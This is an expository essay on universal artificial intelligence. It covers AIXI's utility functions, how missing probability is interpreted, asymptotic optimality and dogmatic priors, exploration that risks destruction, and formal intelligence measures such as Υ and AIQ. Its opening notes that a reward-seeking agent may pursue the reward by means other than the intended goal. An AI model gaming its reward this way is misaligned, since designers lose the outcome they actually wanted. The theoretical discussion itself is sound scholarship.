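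Reward is a convenient goal because the designer does not have to define success in advance. A teacher can reward a good painting without being able to say what makes it good. But the agent's goal is then the reward rather than a good painting, and it may find other ways to get the reward.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) therefore replaces the sum of rewards with a general utility function, which assigns a number to each entire history of actions and percepts. AIXI then maximises the expected value of this function, and its percepts need not contain rewards. Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which values surprising observations for their own sake, is one earlier example that fits this scheme.

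Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be *continuous*, meaning that once a history is long enough, later events can change its utility only slightly. Without discounting, the button that gives 1 − 1/k breaks this condition, because however long the agent has waited, it can still end up with nearly 1 or with 0. Pressing one cycle later is always better, so no best policy exists. With a continuous utility function, a best policy always exists. This allows designers to specify many more goals, but the utility still depends on what the agent does and perceives, so a designer who cares about the world outside has to express that through percepts.

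### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

A utility function of this kind also has to handle histories that end. AIXI's mixture, like Solomonoff's, includes programs that stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next percept add up to less than 1. This is mostly a technical nuisance for a predictor, but for an agent it affects which action is best.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. An agent acts only in response to a percept, so it can't act once its percepts stop. They proved that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0.

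This makes the agent's behaviour depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids certain death whenever another action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, death is the best outcome, and the agent seeks it. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, because it shifts every policy's value equally, but here it can make an agent that avoided death seek it.

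In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t has weight 2 to the power of −t. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent should choose action 1. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes these values to −2 and −1/3, so the agent should then choose action 2.

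AIXI also revises its beliefs about death as it survives, because each percept it receives is evidence against the hypotheses under which it would probably have died by then. Martin and colleagues proved that its estimate of the risk of death on the path it actually takes therefore falls towards zero, whatever the true risk is. AIXI may still believe that actions it has never tried would kill it. Martin and colleagues caution that agents people can build may behave differently.

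Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance instead. If a program stops producing output, it gives no information about the next percept, so the missing probability could belong to any continuation. The mixture then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability.

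To calculate an expected utility from such a set, they use the *Choquet integral*, a generalised average for probabilities that need not add up. For a utility u that is never negative and a mixture ν, it is

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db$$

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that ν gives to a utility of at least b. For ordinary probabilities, this equals the ordinary average. For AIXI's mixture, it equals the lowest average in the set, which comes from assigning all the missing probability to the worst continuations.

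Suppose an action leads to a utility of 0.2 with probability 1/2 and a utility of 1 with probability 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 is missing. If those are the only two possible utilities, the integrand is 1 for b up to 0.2 and 1/4 from there to 1, so the integral is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.4. Assigning the missing 1/4 to the worse outcome also gives 0.4. If the missing 1/4 is instead the probability of death, with a utility of 0, the action's value is 0.35. Rescaling the known probabilities to sum to 1 gives about 0.47.

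The two readings agree when the rewards are non-negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation is then an endless run of zeros, which has the same value as death. They differ on the dangerous action that gives a reward of 2. Under the ignorance reading, the worst continuation after a silence is a reward of 1 in every later cycle, which is no worse than playing safe. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it. Subtracting 3 from every reward no longer changes the choice, since the value of the worst continuation falls by the same amount.

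The missing probability seems better explained by ignorance than by death. The silent programs are in the mixture only because no general procedure can remove them, whether or not the world is dangerous. An agent that could really die would need hypotheses that explicitly represent death, with a low utility assigned to it. Wyeth and Hutter also point out that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest that a well-founded rescaling of the probabilities might be better. The pessimistic rule does have the technical advantage that if a program can approximate the utility function from below, a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. The death reading does not guarantee this when rewards can be negative.

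## In what sense is AIXI optimal?

AIXI is by definition *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. *A Model-Free Universal AI* describes this as AIXI's defining feature. But a Bayes-optimal agent can still do badly in the environment it is actually in. A stronger guarantee would show that, as AIXI learns, its performance approaches that of an agent that knows the true environment μ from the start. Solomonoff's predictor has a guarantee of this kind, and Hutter looked for one for AIXI.

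### What Hutter proved

*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average performance than AIXI, because every environment has a positive weight. But AIXI has the highest weighted average by definition.

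Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a minimum requirement and added *balanced* Pareto optimality, which means that if another policy beats AIXI in some environments, its weighted losses in the others are at least as large as its weighted gains. This still allows a policy to do much better than AIXI in a complex environment, because complex environments have little weight. A 10-bit environment has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one, so a policy that earned 0.0005 less than AIXI in the first could earn about 0.5 more in the second.

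Hutter's main theorem is about *self-optimising* policies. As the lifetime grows, the average reward of such a policy approaches that of an agent that knows μ, whichever environment in a given class is the true one. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising in a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is too. Let V* be the best possible average reward in an environment, V^ξ the Bayes-optimal policy's average and Ṽ the average of some other policy. Then

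$$w_\mu\,(V^*_\mu - V^{\xi}_\mu)\;\le\;\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,(V^*_\nu - \tilde V_\nu)$$

where the w are the prior weights. The right-hand side is the other policy's weighted total shortfall. The Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest weighted total of all policies, and its shortfall in μ is only one part of that total. Suppose μ has a weight of 1/1,024 and the other policy comes within 0.0001 of the best average everywhere. The Bayes-optimal policy then comes within about 0.1 of it in μ, and this gap goes to zero if the other policy's does.

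The theorem applies to *ergodic Markov decision processes*. In a Markov decision process, the next observation depends only on the present observation and action. It is ergodic if some policy keeps returning to every state, so no mistake is permanent. For a finite set of such processes, Hutter's bound on the shortfall is proportional to the lifetime to the power of −1/3, so a lifetime a thousand times as long makes the bound ten times smaller. He also proved a version for discounted future reward, which requires the effective horizon to keep growing so that the agent can explore for a long time while using up only a negligible part of it. This condition holds for weights of 1/k² but not for geometric discounting.

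The theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments, which AIXI was designed for. In one such environment, starting with action L leads to a reward of 1 forever and starting with R leads to 0 forever. In another, the rewards are reversed. Whatever the agent does first, it gets 0 forever in one of them, so no policy is self-optimising in a class that contains both. Hutter acknowledged that no universal agent, including AIXI, can be self-optimising in general.

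### How AIXI stops exploring

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed a more lenient standard. At each step, they compare the value of the agent's policy with that of the best policy from the same position, considering only histories that the agent's own policy produces. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the gap in value shrinks to zero in every computable environment. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero in every computable environment, so the agent can keep making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough. Past losses don't count under either definition, so an agent that enters a trap where every reward is 0 counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from there.

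Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the proof shows that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and the result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the change never happening, 1/4 to the action giving 1 from the start, and progressively smaller probabilities to later steps. Its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the uncertain action once at the start, and continuing with it only if it gives 1, has value 0.5875. Never trying it has value 0.5, so the agent should explore at first.

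Now suppose that the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that the change never comes is then 102/103. Trying again would have a value of 0.45 if the change never comes and at most 1 if it does, so its expected value is at most about 0.455. The safe action has a value of 0.5, so the agent returns to it. The safe action gives no information about the uncertain one, so this calculation never changes. If the uncertain action starts giving a reward of 1 at step 1,000, the agent never finds out and gets half the reward it could.

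### Limits for every agent

Lattimore and Hutter found that agents other than AIXI face limits too. No computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, because for each such policy there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses. Legg had used the same argument against computable predictors.

No deterministic policy, computable or not, can be strongly asymptotically optimal. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the action "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because each run would pull its value well below 0.5. A second environment is identical up to that time, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" makes every further "down" give a reward of 1. The policy never makes such a run, so it receives the same percepts in both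 environments. In the second, its value stays at or below 0.5 when at least 0.75 is achievable.

Weak optimality is possible with geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's policy normally acts as if it were in the first environment on a fixed list that fits the history. At each step t, it also has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of random actions that lasts log t steps. Around step 1,000, a burst lasts about seven steps and the agent explores roughly 0.7% of the time. Around step 1,000,000, it explores about 0.0014% of the time. The bursts never stop, and they grow longer than any fixed effective horizon, so one of them eventually contains the actions that would reveal a serious error in the agent's model.

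This balance is impossible if the horizon grows too fast. With weights of 1/(k(k+1)), half of the remaining weight at age t lies in the next t cycles. To get the best reward, the agent may then have to choose "down" for as long as it has already lived, and an agent that kept doing so would spend too much of its life on it. Yet these weights satisfy the condition in Hutter's theorem on ergodic processes. A growing horizon helps if the agent can learn everything it needs in a phase that is short compared with the horizon, but hurts if there may always be something that takes longer to discover.

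### A prior that prevents exploration

These results do not depend on a strange prior, but a strange prior can make AIXI's behaviour much worse. Suppose action L gives a reward of 0.5 at each step. The agent believes that action R leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever with probability 0.4, and otherwise to 0 forever, whatever the agent does afterwards. With 10 steps left, the expected total reward is 5 for L and 4 for R. With 1,000 steps left, it is 500 for L and 400 for R. Using L for a while before switching to R doesn't help, because L gives no information about R, so the probability stays at 0.4.

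The agent therefore never tries R, whatever its horizon, even if R is the good action and would give twice as much reward. In the earlier example with the actions L and R, the agent could return to L after a bad result, so a longer horizon made exploration more attractive. Here it tries R only if R is more than 50% likely to be good, because a longer horizon increases the possible loss as much as the possible gain.

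If the probability that R is good were only 0.01, the agent would stay with L even if L paid 0.02. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, extended this idea to any computable policy π. They constructed an environment ν that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. After any other action, every reward is 0 forever. They then defined a new mixture:

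$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal mixture, since every environment in ξ keeps positive weight. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that leaving π gives zero reward forever. Any other action is then worth at most about 0.0099, so the agent follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. More data does not correct it, because ν and ξ make the same predictions as long as the agent follows π.

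In sequence prediction, for instance, a policy π might get only every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this failure because later punishments do not affect its choice.

Hutter defended Solomonoff's predictor by arguing that the choice among reasonable reference machines matters little once there is enough data. This defence fails for AIXI. An obvious test of a reasonable machine is that it and a standard machine can each imitate the other using a short translator. The dogmatic machine passes this test if π is a simple rule such as "always choose L". With ε = 0.01, it needs 7 extra bits to imitate the standard machine. The translator in the other direction has to contain π, but a simple rule takes few bits. Leike and Hutter consider such machines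 unnatural, though nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily universal machines simulate each other, but the stationary distribution he was looking for does not exist.

AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy still converges to the true value. In the example, it correctly predicts that L will yield a reward of 0.5. But it may stay wrong forever about actions it never takes, whereas a sequence predictor sees the correct symbol whatever it guessed.

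Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so AIXI shares this property even with a policy that always chooses L. Any proposed improvement on a policy must at some point choose a different action after the same history. Some computable environment produces that history and then gives reward 1 forever for the original policy's action and 0 forever for any other. The proposed improvement does worse in that environment, so it is not a Pareto improvement.

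Balanced Pareto optimality distinguishes between policies, but the ranking depends on the reference machine. Scores on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence are the same weighted averages, so they depend on it too. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory". This dependence does not affect Hutter's theorem on ergodic processes, which, with a growing horizon, holds for any prior that gives the true process some weight.

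### Agents that explore more

An agent can avoid these failures by exploring more than its prior recommends. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) studied one such method, an old one, in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon, and then picks again. In the example, each pick has a 0.4 probability of being a world where R is good, so the probability that the agent hasn't tried R after ten rounds is about 0.6%.

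Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best value goes to zero in every environment to which the prior gives positive weight. They also considered *regret*, the expected reward an agent loses by not following the best policy for the true environment from the start. Thompson sampling brings the average regret per step to zero, but only under further assumptions, above all that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In the example, the agent cannot recover if R is bad, and it loses 0.5 in every later step.

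An *optimistic* agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that still fits its observations, so it would try R at once. Peter Sunehag and Hutter proved that optimistic agents are asymptotically optimal in restricted classes of environments. Adding occasional random actions is not enough in general. If the probability of a random action at step t is 1/t, the agent may never discover something visible only at increasingly rare moments.

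Leike and Hutter's paper listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, citing a 2011 proof that covers only deterministic policies. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, found a randomised policy that achieves it if the effective horizon stays bounded. Their agent, Inq, considers exploratory expeditions of every length and is more likely to follow those from which it expects more information. The information to gain is finite, so the probability of exploring falls to zero. Inq decides again at every step whether to continue, because committing to long expeditions would repeatedly lower its value. This makes the method extremely slow. The probability of choosing a particular five-step expedition at all five steps is at most about 1 in 76 billion.

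*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends additional exploration, such as Thompson sampling, as a remedy for bad priors. In the L and R example, an agent that uses Thompson sampling eventually tries R, after which it earns 1 per step if R is good and 0 if R is bad. Under the agent's own prior, its expected long-run average is therefore 0.4, compared with 0.5 if it never explores. Asymptotic optimality doesn't count this loss, because its definition disregards how the agent got into the trap.

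### What exploration costs

Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that this danger is general. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and its actual environment never lets it settle into near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it no longer has a real chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

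The proof rests on hypotheses that no amount of experience can exclude. Even if an agent has carried out a dangerous plan a thousand times without any benefit, some computable environment fits that history and gives the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. An agent that is optimal in every computable environment has to test this possibility, and the same argument then applies to the next attempt. It therefore carries out every computable plan infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps coming back. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its probability of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

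Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges that the risk isn't worth it. They give the example of one of their own number, who wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. This is a good defence of caution, but it doesn't justify every case in which AIXI stops exploring. In their own example of an action that might one day yield a reward of 1, trying again means giving up a single reward of 0.5 and endangers nothing.

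Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor, possibly a human, choose its actions. Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more, and the probability that it defers goes to zero over time. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, provided that its effective horizon stays bounded. In a simple simulated environment with permanent dangers and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. However, if the mentor in the L and R example always chooses L, Mentee is guaranteed only 0.5. Its exploration is also only as safe as the mentor's choices.

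### Optimality relative to a prior

Hutter defends AIXI by arguing that Bayes-optimality may be enough. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) compares AIXI with Laplace's rule and John Gittins's solution for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. People accept both as optimal because they follow from a prior and a goal, and AIXI "may simply be regarded as (Bayes-)optimal by construction".

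This defence is persuasive for irreversible choices. In the L and R example, no policy does as well as possible both when R is good and when it is bad, and the agent can't safely find out which is true. It has to rely on a prior, and refusing to choose amounts to choosing L. But the defence assumes that the prior is sensible, and the dogmatic prior shows that a universal prior need not be. Someone who doesn't share AIXI's prior has little reason to expect it to do well, even after it has had a long time to learn.

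Asymptotic optimality does not depend on the prior, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's thesis, concludes that it is the only notion of optimality for this problem that is both objective and non-trivial. But the thesis also points out that asymptotic optimality ignores any finite number of steps. An agent can waste its first million steps and still be asymptotically optimal, even though the earliest rewards count the most under geometric discounting.

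## How can intelligence be defined and measured for any machine?

AIXI shows how the best possible agent would behave, given a prior. Legg and Hutter also wanted to measure every other agent, from a program that acts at random to a person, so they used the quantity that AIXI maximises as a score.

### From ten definitions to one formula

Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions of human intelligence. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote about adapting to circumstances. W. V. Bingham wrote about solving new problems, and David Wechsler about acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment. All ten definitions describe an individual interacting with its surroundings. They also imply that the individual can succeed or fail, so it must have a goal. Their emphasis on learning implies that it doesn't fully know its surroundings beforehand.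 Legg and Hutter combined these features by informally defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

Other experts define intelligence by listing abilities. For example, 52 of them signed a statement that includes reasoning, planning and abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter left such lists out of their definition because they regard intelligence as the effect of whatever abilities an agent has, including some that humans may lack.

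They then replaced each part of the informal definition with something mathematical. The score of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, V is the policy's value in the environment μ, and K(μ) is the complexity of μ in bits. The weights add up to less than 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. AIXI has the highest possible score, but Legg and Hutter derived the measure from a ranking that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations, so the score is not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent.

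The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An environment can be complex but easy if it produces very complicated observations and gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter chose complexity because they wanted agents to benefit, on average, from preferring simple hypotheses. In their example, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. An intelligent player notices the pattern and is saying yes every time by the 13th note, not knowing that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to it. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive by luck. If describing the exception takes ten extra bits, this environment has 1/1,024 of the weight of the one in which the pattern continues, so the intelligent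 player still gets the better score overall.

### How simple agents compare

No program can compute Υ, because none can compute K. Legg and Hutter could still argue for a ranking of some simple agents. Only agents that try to do badly score lower than one that acts at random. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it plays only chess, which is a single environment with a small weight.

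A program that keeps a table of observations, actions and average rewards does better than both, since it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. But it fails in an environment that rewards the agent only when its action differs from its previous one. A program that also remembers the round before last would learn to alternate. These two programs do badly in an environment modelled on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward and climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down on the next turn. Alternately climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much in total as resting, but an agent has to plan two steps ahead to discover this.

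These comparisons are plausible but informal, and Legg and Hutter admit that for more complicated agents it is usually hard to establish which scores higher. They did not know where humans would rank, but thought people might score lower than some learning algorithms because much of the brain processes information from human sense organs.

### Two machines, two rankings

An example with three environments and two agents shows how the formula works and where it is weak. The environments have complexities of 3, 5 and 8 bits on one reference machine, and 8, 5 and 3 bits on another.

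| Environment | Value of agent A | Value of agent B | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/8 | 1/256 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/256 | 1/8 |

On machine 1, agent A scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 + 0.1/256, or about 0.119, and agent B scores about 0.094. A leads although B is much better in two of the three environments, because the first environment has four times the weight of the second and 32 times the weight of the third. On machine 2, B leads by 0.143 to 0.022, even though both agents behave exactly as before.

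Switching machines changes each complexity by at most the length of a translator program. If the translators are five bits long in each direction, any weight can grow or shrink by a factor of up to 32. The theorem therefore guarantees the order of two agents only if one scores more than 1,024 times as much as the other. Real translators are far longer than five bits, so in practice the theorem guarantees almost nothing about rankings.

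Legg and Hutter acknowledged that using a different reference machine can change the ranking of agents. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, which they expected to give roughly the same results for highly intelligent agents.

Leike and Hutter later proved, for a version of the measure with discounting, that without such a restriction even AIXI can score near the minimum. The lowest-scoring agent on a given reference machine plans like AIXI but minimises reward. No computer can run this agent, but a finite table of its early moves scores almost as badly, because later rewards hardly count. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI follows the table. It then maximises reward according to its own reference machine but scores close to the minimum on the original one.

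It is even easier to keep AIXI unchanged and change the measure. Suppose AIXI's first action is L, and one environment gives a reward of 0 forever after L and 1 forever after any other first action. If the measure uses a reference machine that puts 99% of the weight on this environment, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.99. With another reference machine, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

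Leike and Hutter also constructed a machine on which all agents with a fixed lifetime get the same intelligence score. If there are two possible actions and the lifetime is m steps, every program on this machine starts with m extra bits. Each bit determines whether the environment receives the agent's action at that step or the opposite one. All patterns of bits are equally likely, so the agent's choices make no difference on average.

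Nobody would choose these machines for a serious test, but they show that being a mathematical formula does not make Υ objective. Choosing a machine means judging which environments matter, and a score means little unless the machine is reported with it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* mentions a partial remedy, a "symmetric" prior that gives the random agent a score of exactly 1/2. This provides a natural midpoint but doesn't determine the order of the other agents.

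### A test that a computer can run

The first usable tests based on these ideas left out interaction. In José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, as Legg and Hutter describe it, the test-taker gives the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). The test uses a measure of each sequence's complexity that also takes running time into account, which makes the measure computable. People have taken the test, with intuitively reasonable results. But the answers have no effect on what comes next, so the C-Test cannot measure whether an agent explores well.

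*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned the formula into a test with interactive environments, called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test generates environments by writing programs at random. Each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of coming up, so the sample already contains the formula's weights. The agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sample, with no need to compute any complexities. This saves a great deal of computing, since the C-Test had to run over two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

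Legg and Veness used BF, a tiny programming language with eight instructions, as their reference machine. The instructions move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number under it, read input, write output, and start or end a loop. In every cycle, the environment program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward and an observation. Legg and Veness added a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They discarded the programs that took more than 1,000 steps in any cycle, which were about 10% of the total.

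Rewards ranged from −100 to +100, and the first bit of each program determined whether their signs were reversed. Legg and Veness ran every program with both values of that bit, so a random agent gains as much from one version as it loses from the other, and its AIQ is zero.

They tested six agents. Random ignores everything, and Freq records the average reward of each action but does not use observations. Three others use versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. The last, MC-AIXI, is a computable approximation to AIXI. They tested all but MC-AIXI, which needs far more computing, on 10,000 sampled programs at each setting.

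In trials of 100,000 cycles, the scores rose in the order Legg and Veness had expected: Random, Freq, the three forms of Q-learning from the simplest to the most refined, and MC-AIXI. Shorter trials lowered the scores, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly. Giving MC-AIXI more time to search ahead always raised its score. Basing its predictions on more of the past seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight, though the error bars were too wide to be sure.

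The ranking held when Legg and Veness tried 2, 10 and 20 tape symbols instead of 5, swapped the order of rewards and observations, and raised the time limit. But these machines were all minor variants of BF, and Legg and Veness had tried no other reference machine. They were somewhat encouraged that their first choice had worked.

The test shows that the formula still gives sensible results when approximated. It is weaker evidence that the formula measures intelligence, because it only checked whether six familiar programs ranked in the expected order. It is also unclear how people would do. Legg and Veness looked at some of the environments and found many of those with 30-symbol programs incomprehensible. In a related test by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, humans did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspected that the simple random structure of that test's environments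 suited algorithms better than people.

A reference machine could instead resemble the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. Legg and Veness thought this would be the best choice among complex machines, though much harder to develop. Such a machine would make the scores more useful, but the measure would lose some of its intended neutrality.

### Does efficiency belong in the definition?

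Υ has no term for the amount of computation an agent uses. Pei Wang defined intelligence in 1995 as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. AIXI lacks knowledge of its environment but has unlimited resources, so it does not count as intelligent under Wang's definition.

Legg and Hutter replied that a requirement of limited resources is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are unavoidable, every real agent is already subject to them, so the requirement adds nothing. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also noted that people do not normally judge intelligence relative to resources. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

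Ben Goertzel's definition of intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments is closer to theirs. He expected an AI system he was developing to do arbitrarily well on the ranking behind Υ, given sufficient resources. In a formal version of 2010, however, he weighted goals and environments by how much they matter to a particular kind of agent, and in one variant he divided performance by the resources used. The story about the rat is a good objection to this division, under which an agent that scores 0.1 with one unit of computing would beat one that scores 0.9 with ten.

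The reply is less convincing against Wang, who argued that scarce resources create the problem that intelligence solves and did not propose dividing anything by resources. An agent with unlimited computing never has to decide what to think about next or what to ignore. Leaving scarcity out of a definition of intelligence has a strange consequence, similar to one that the philosopher Ned Block had raised against the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. Block imagined a machine that passes by looking up its answers in a gigantic table.

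Leike and Hutter note that an agent can score almost as well as AIXI on Υ by memorising what AIXI would do in the early steps. If γ = 0.95, the first 90 steps contain 99% of the discount weight, so a table with AIXI's action for every history of that length scores within 0.01 of AIXI. Even with only two possible percepts, the table needs more than 10²⁷ entries. Legg and Hutter accept such cases because they care only about what a machine can do, not how it does it. This is consistent, but it makes Υ a measure of performance, and many people use "intelligence" to mean whatever makes good performance possible without such a table.

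### Optimisation without a reward signal

Yudkowsky's idea of an optimisation process, which steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes, does not need a reward signal. In 2008 he proposed a way to measure it. An observer ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, counts those that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and calculates

$$\text{optimisation power}=-\log_2\frac{\text{outcomes at least as good}}{\text{all outcomes}}$$

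An agent that achieves the fourth best of 1,024 outcomes has an optimisation power of 8 bits. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence also requires efficiency and success in many domains.

His measure handles easy environments better than Υ does. If every outcome is equally good, the fraction is 1 and the optimisation power is zero, whereas Υ gives every agent full marks in an environment that always pays the maximum. (Such environments raise all scores equally, so they don't affect the ranking.)

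But the result depends on how the observer counts outcomes. If the observer describes the 1,020 worse outcomes in more detail and counts each as eight, the same achievement measures about 11 bits instead of 8. The choice of how to count is as arbitrary as the choice of a reference machine. The observer also has to know what the agent prefers, and as Roko pointed out in a comment, any behaviour is optimal for some set of preferences.

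Legg and Hutter avoid the second problem because the tester sets the rewards and so knows what counts as success. They admit that this is a simplification. Strictly speaking, reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to make it. They include the goal system in the environment to keep the formula simple.

### A deliberately human yardstick

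In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, rejected the attempt to define intelligence without reference to humans. He defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge (its *priors*), its experience and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. If two systems start with the same priors and practise equally long on tasks they did not know in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

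This definition separates intelligence from skill, because developers can give a program skill through priors or data. Chollet describes a program that stores situations with the right action for each, and treats a new situation like the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited practice, such a program can master any video game, but it never gets better at handling unfamiliar situations. His real example was OpenAI Five, which learned a version of the video game Dota 2 with only 16 of its more than 100 characters. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, weaker players found ways to beat it reliably.

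In Chollet's formal set-up, the intelligent system writes a separate *skill program* for each task. During training, the system keeps revising the program in response to feedback. During evaluation, the program faces new situations without any further help from the system. Deep Blue's victories are therefore weak evidence of its own intelligence, because Deep Blue is a skill program and the intelligence belonged to the engineers who wrote it.

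Chollet objected to Legg and Hutter that no single scale can be absolute, because intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks. Human intelligence seems general to people only because they rarely attempt tasks they are bad at. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few cities, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest city next. Chollet compares this with physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but would not survive on Venus or in most other places in the universe.

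He therefore proposed to measure machines on tasks that matter to humans, and to assume only the knowledge that humans are born with. He based his account of that knowledge on a psychological theory called *Core Knowledge*. According to the theory, people are born expecting that objects hold together and don't vanish, and that some objects are agents with goals. They also have a basic sense of small numbers and geometry. A fair test should not require language, arrows or anything else that people have to learn.

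Opponents of universal intelligence sometimes cite the *No Free Lunch theorem*, which states that all optimisation methods do equally well on average over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter had already answered that the theorem gives all problems equal weight, whereas their measure, Υ, favours simple ones. Chollet agrees that equal weights do not describe the real universe. But the weights in Υ don't describe it either. His argument that every measure has a scope seems right, and in Υ the reference machine largely determines that scope.

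This doesn't mean the scope has to be human. Chollet calls a human frame of reference "not only legitimate, it is necessary", because human tasks are currently the only range that researchers can meaningfully study. That practical reason would not rule out defining a range of tasks for rats, or for machines that work where no human could.

Despite this dispute, Legg and Hutter partly agree with Chollet about learning. When they asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, they concluded that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. They differ from Chollet on how to treat practice before a test. According to Legg and Veness, Legg and Hutter suggested letting agents train on sample environments first. Chollet would count that training as experience and expect more skill in return. His approach is better for finding out how well a system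 would cope with something new, while Υ comes closer to measuring how well the system performs, which is what a user wants to know.

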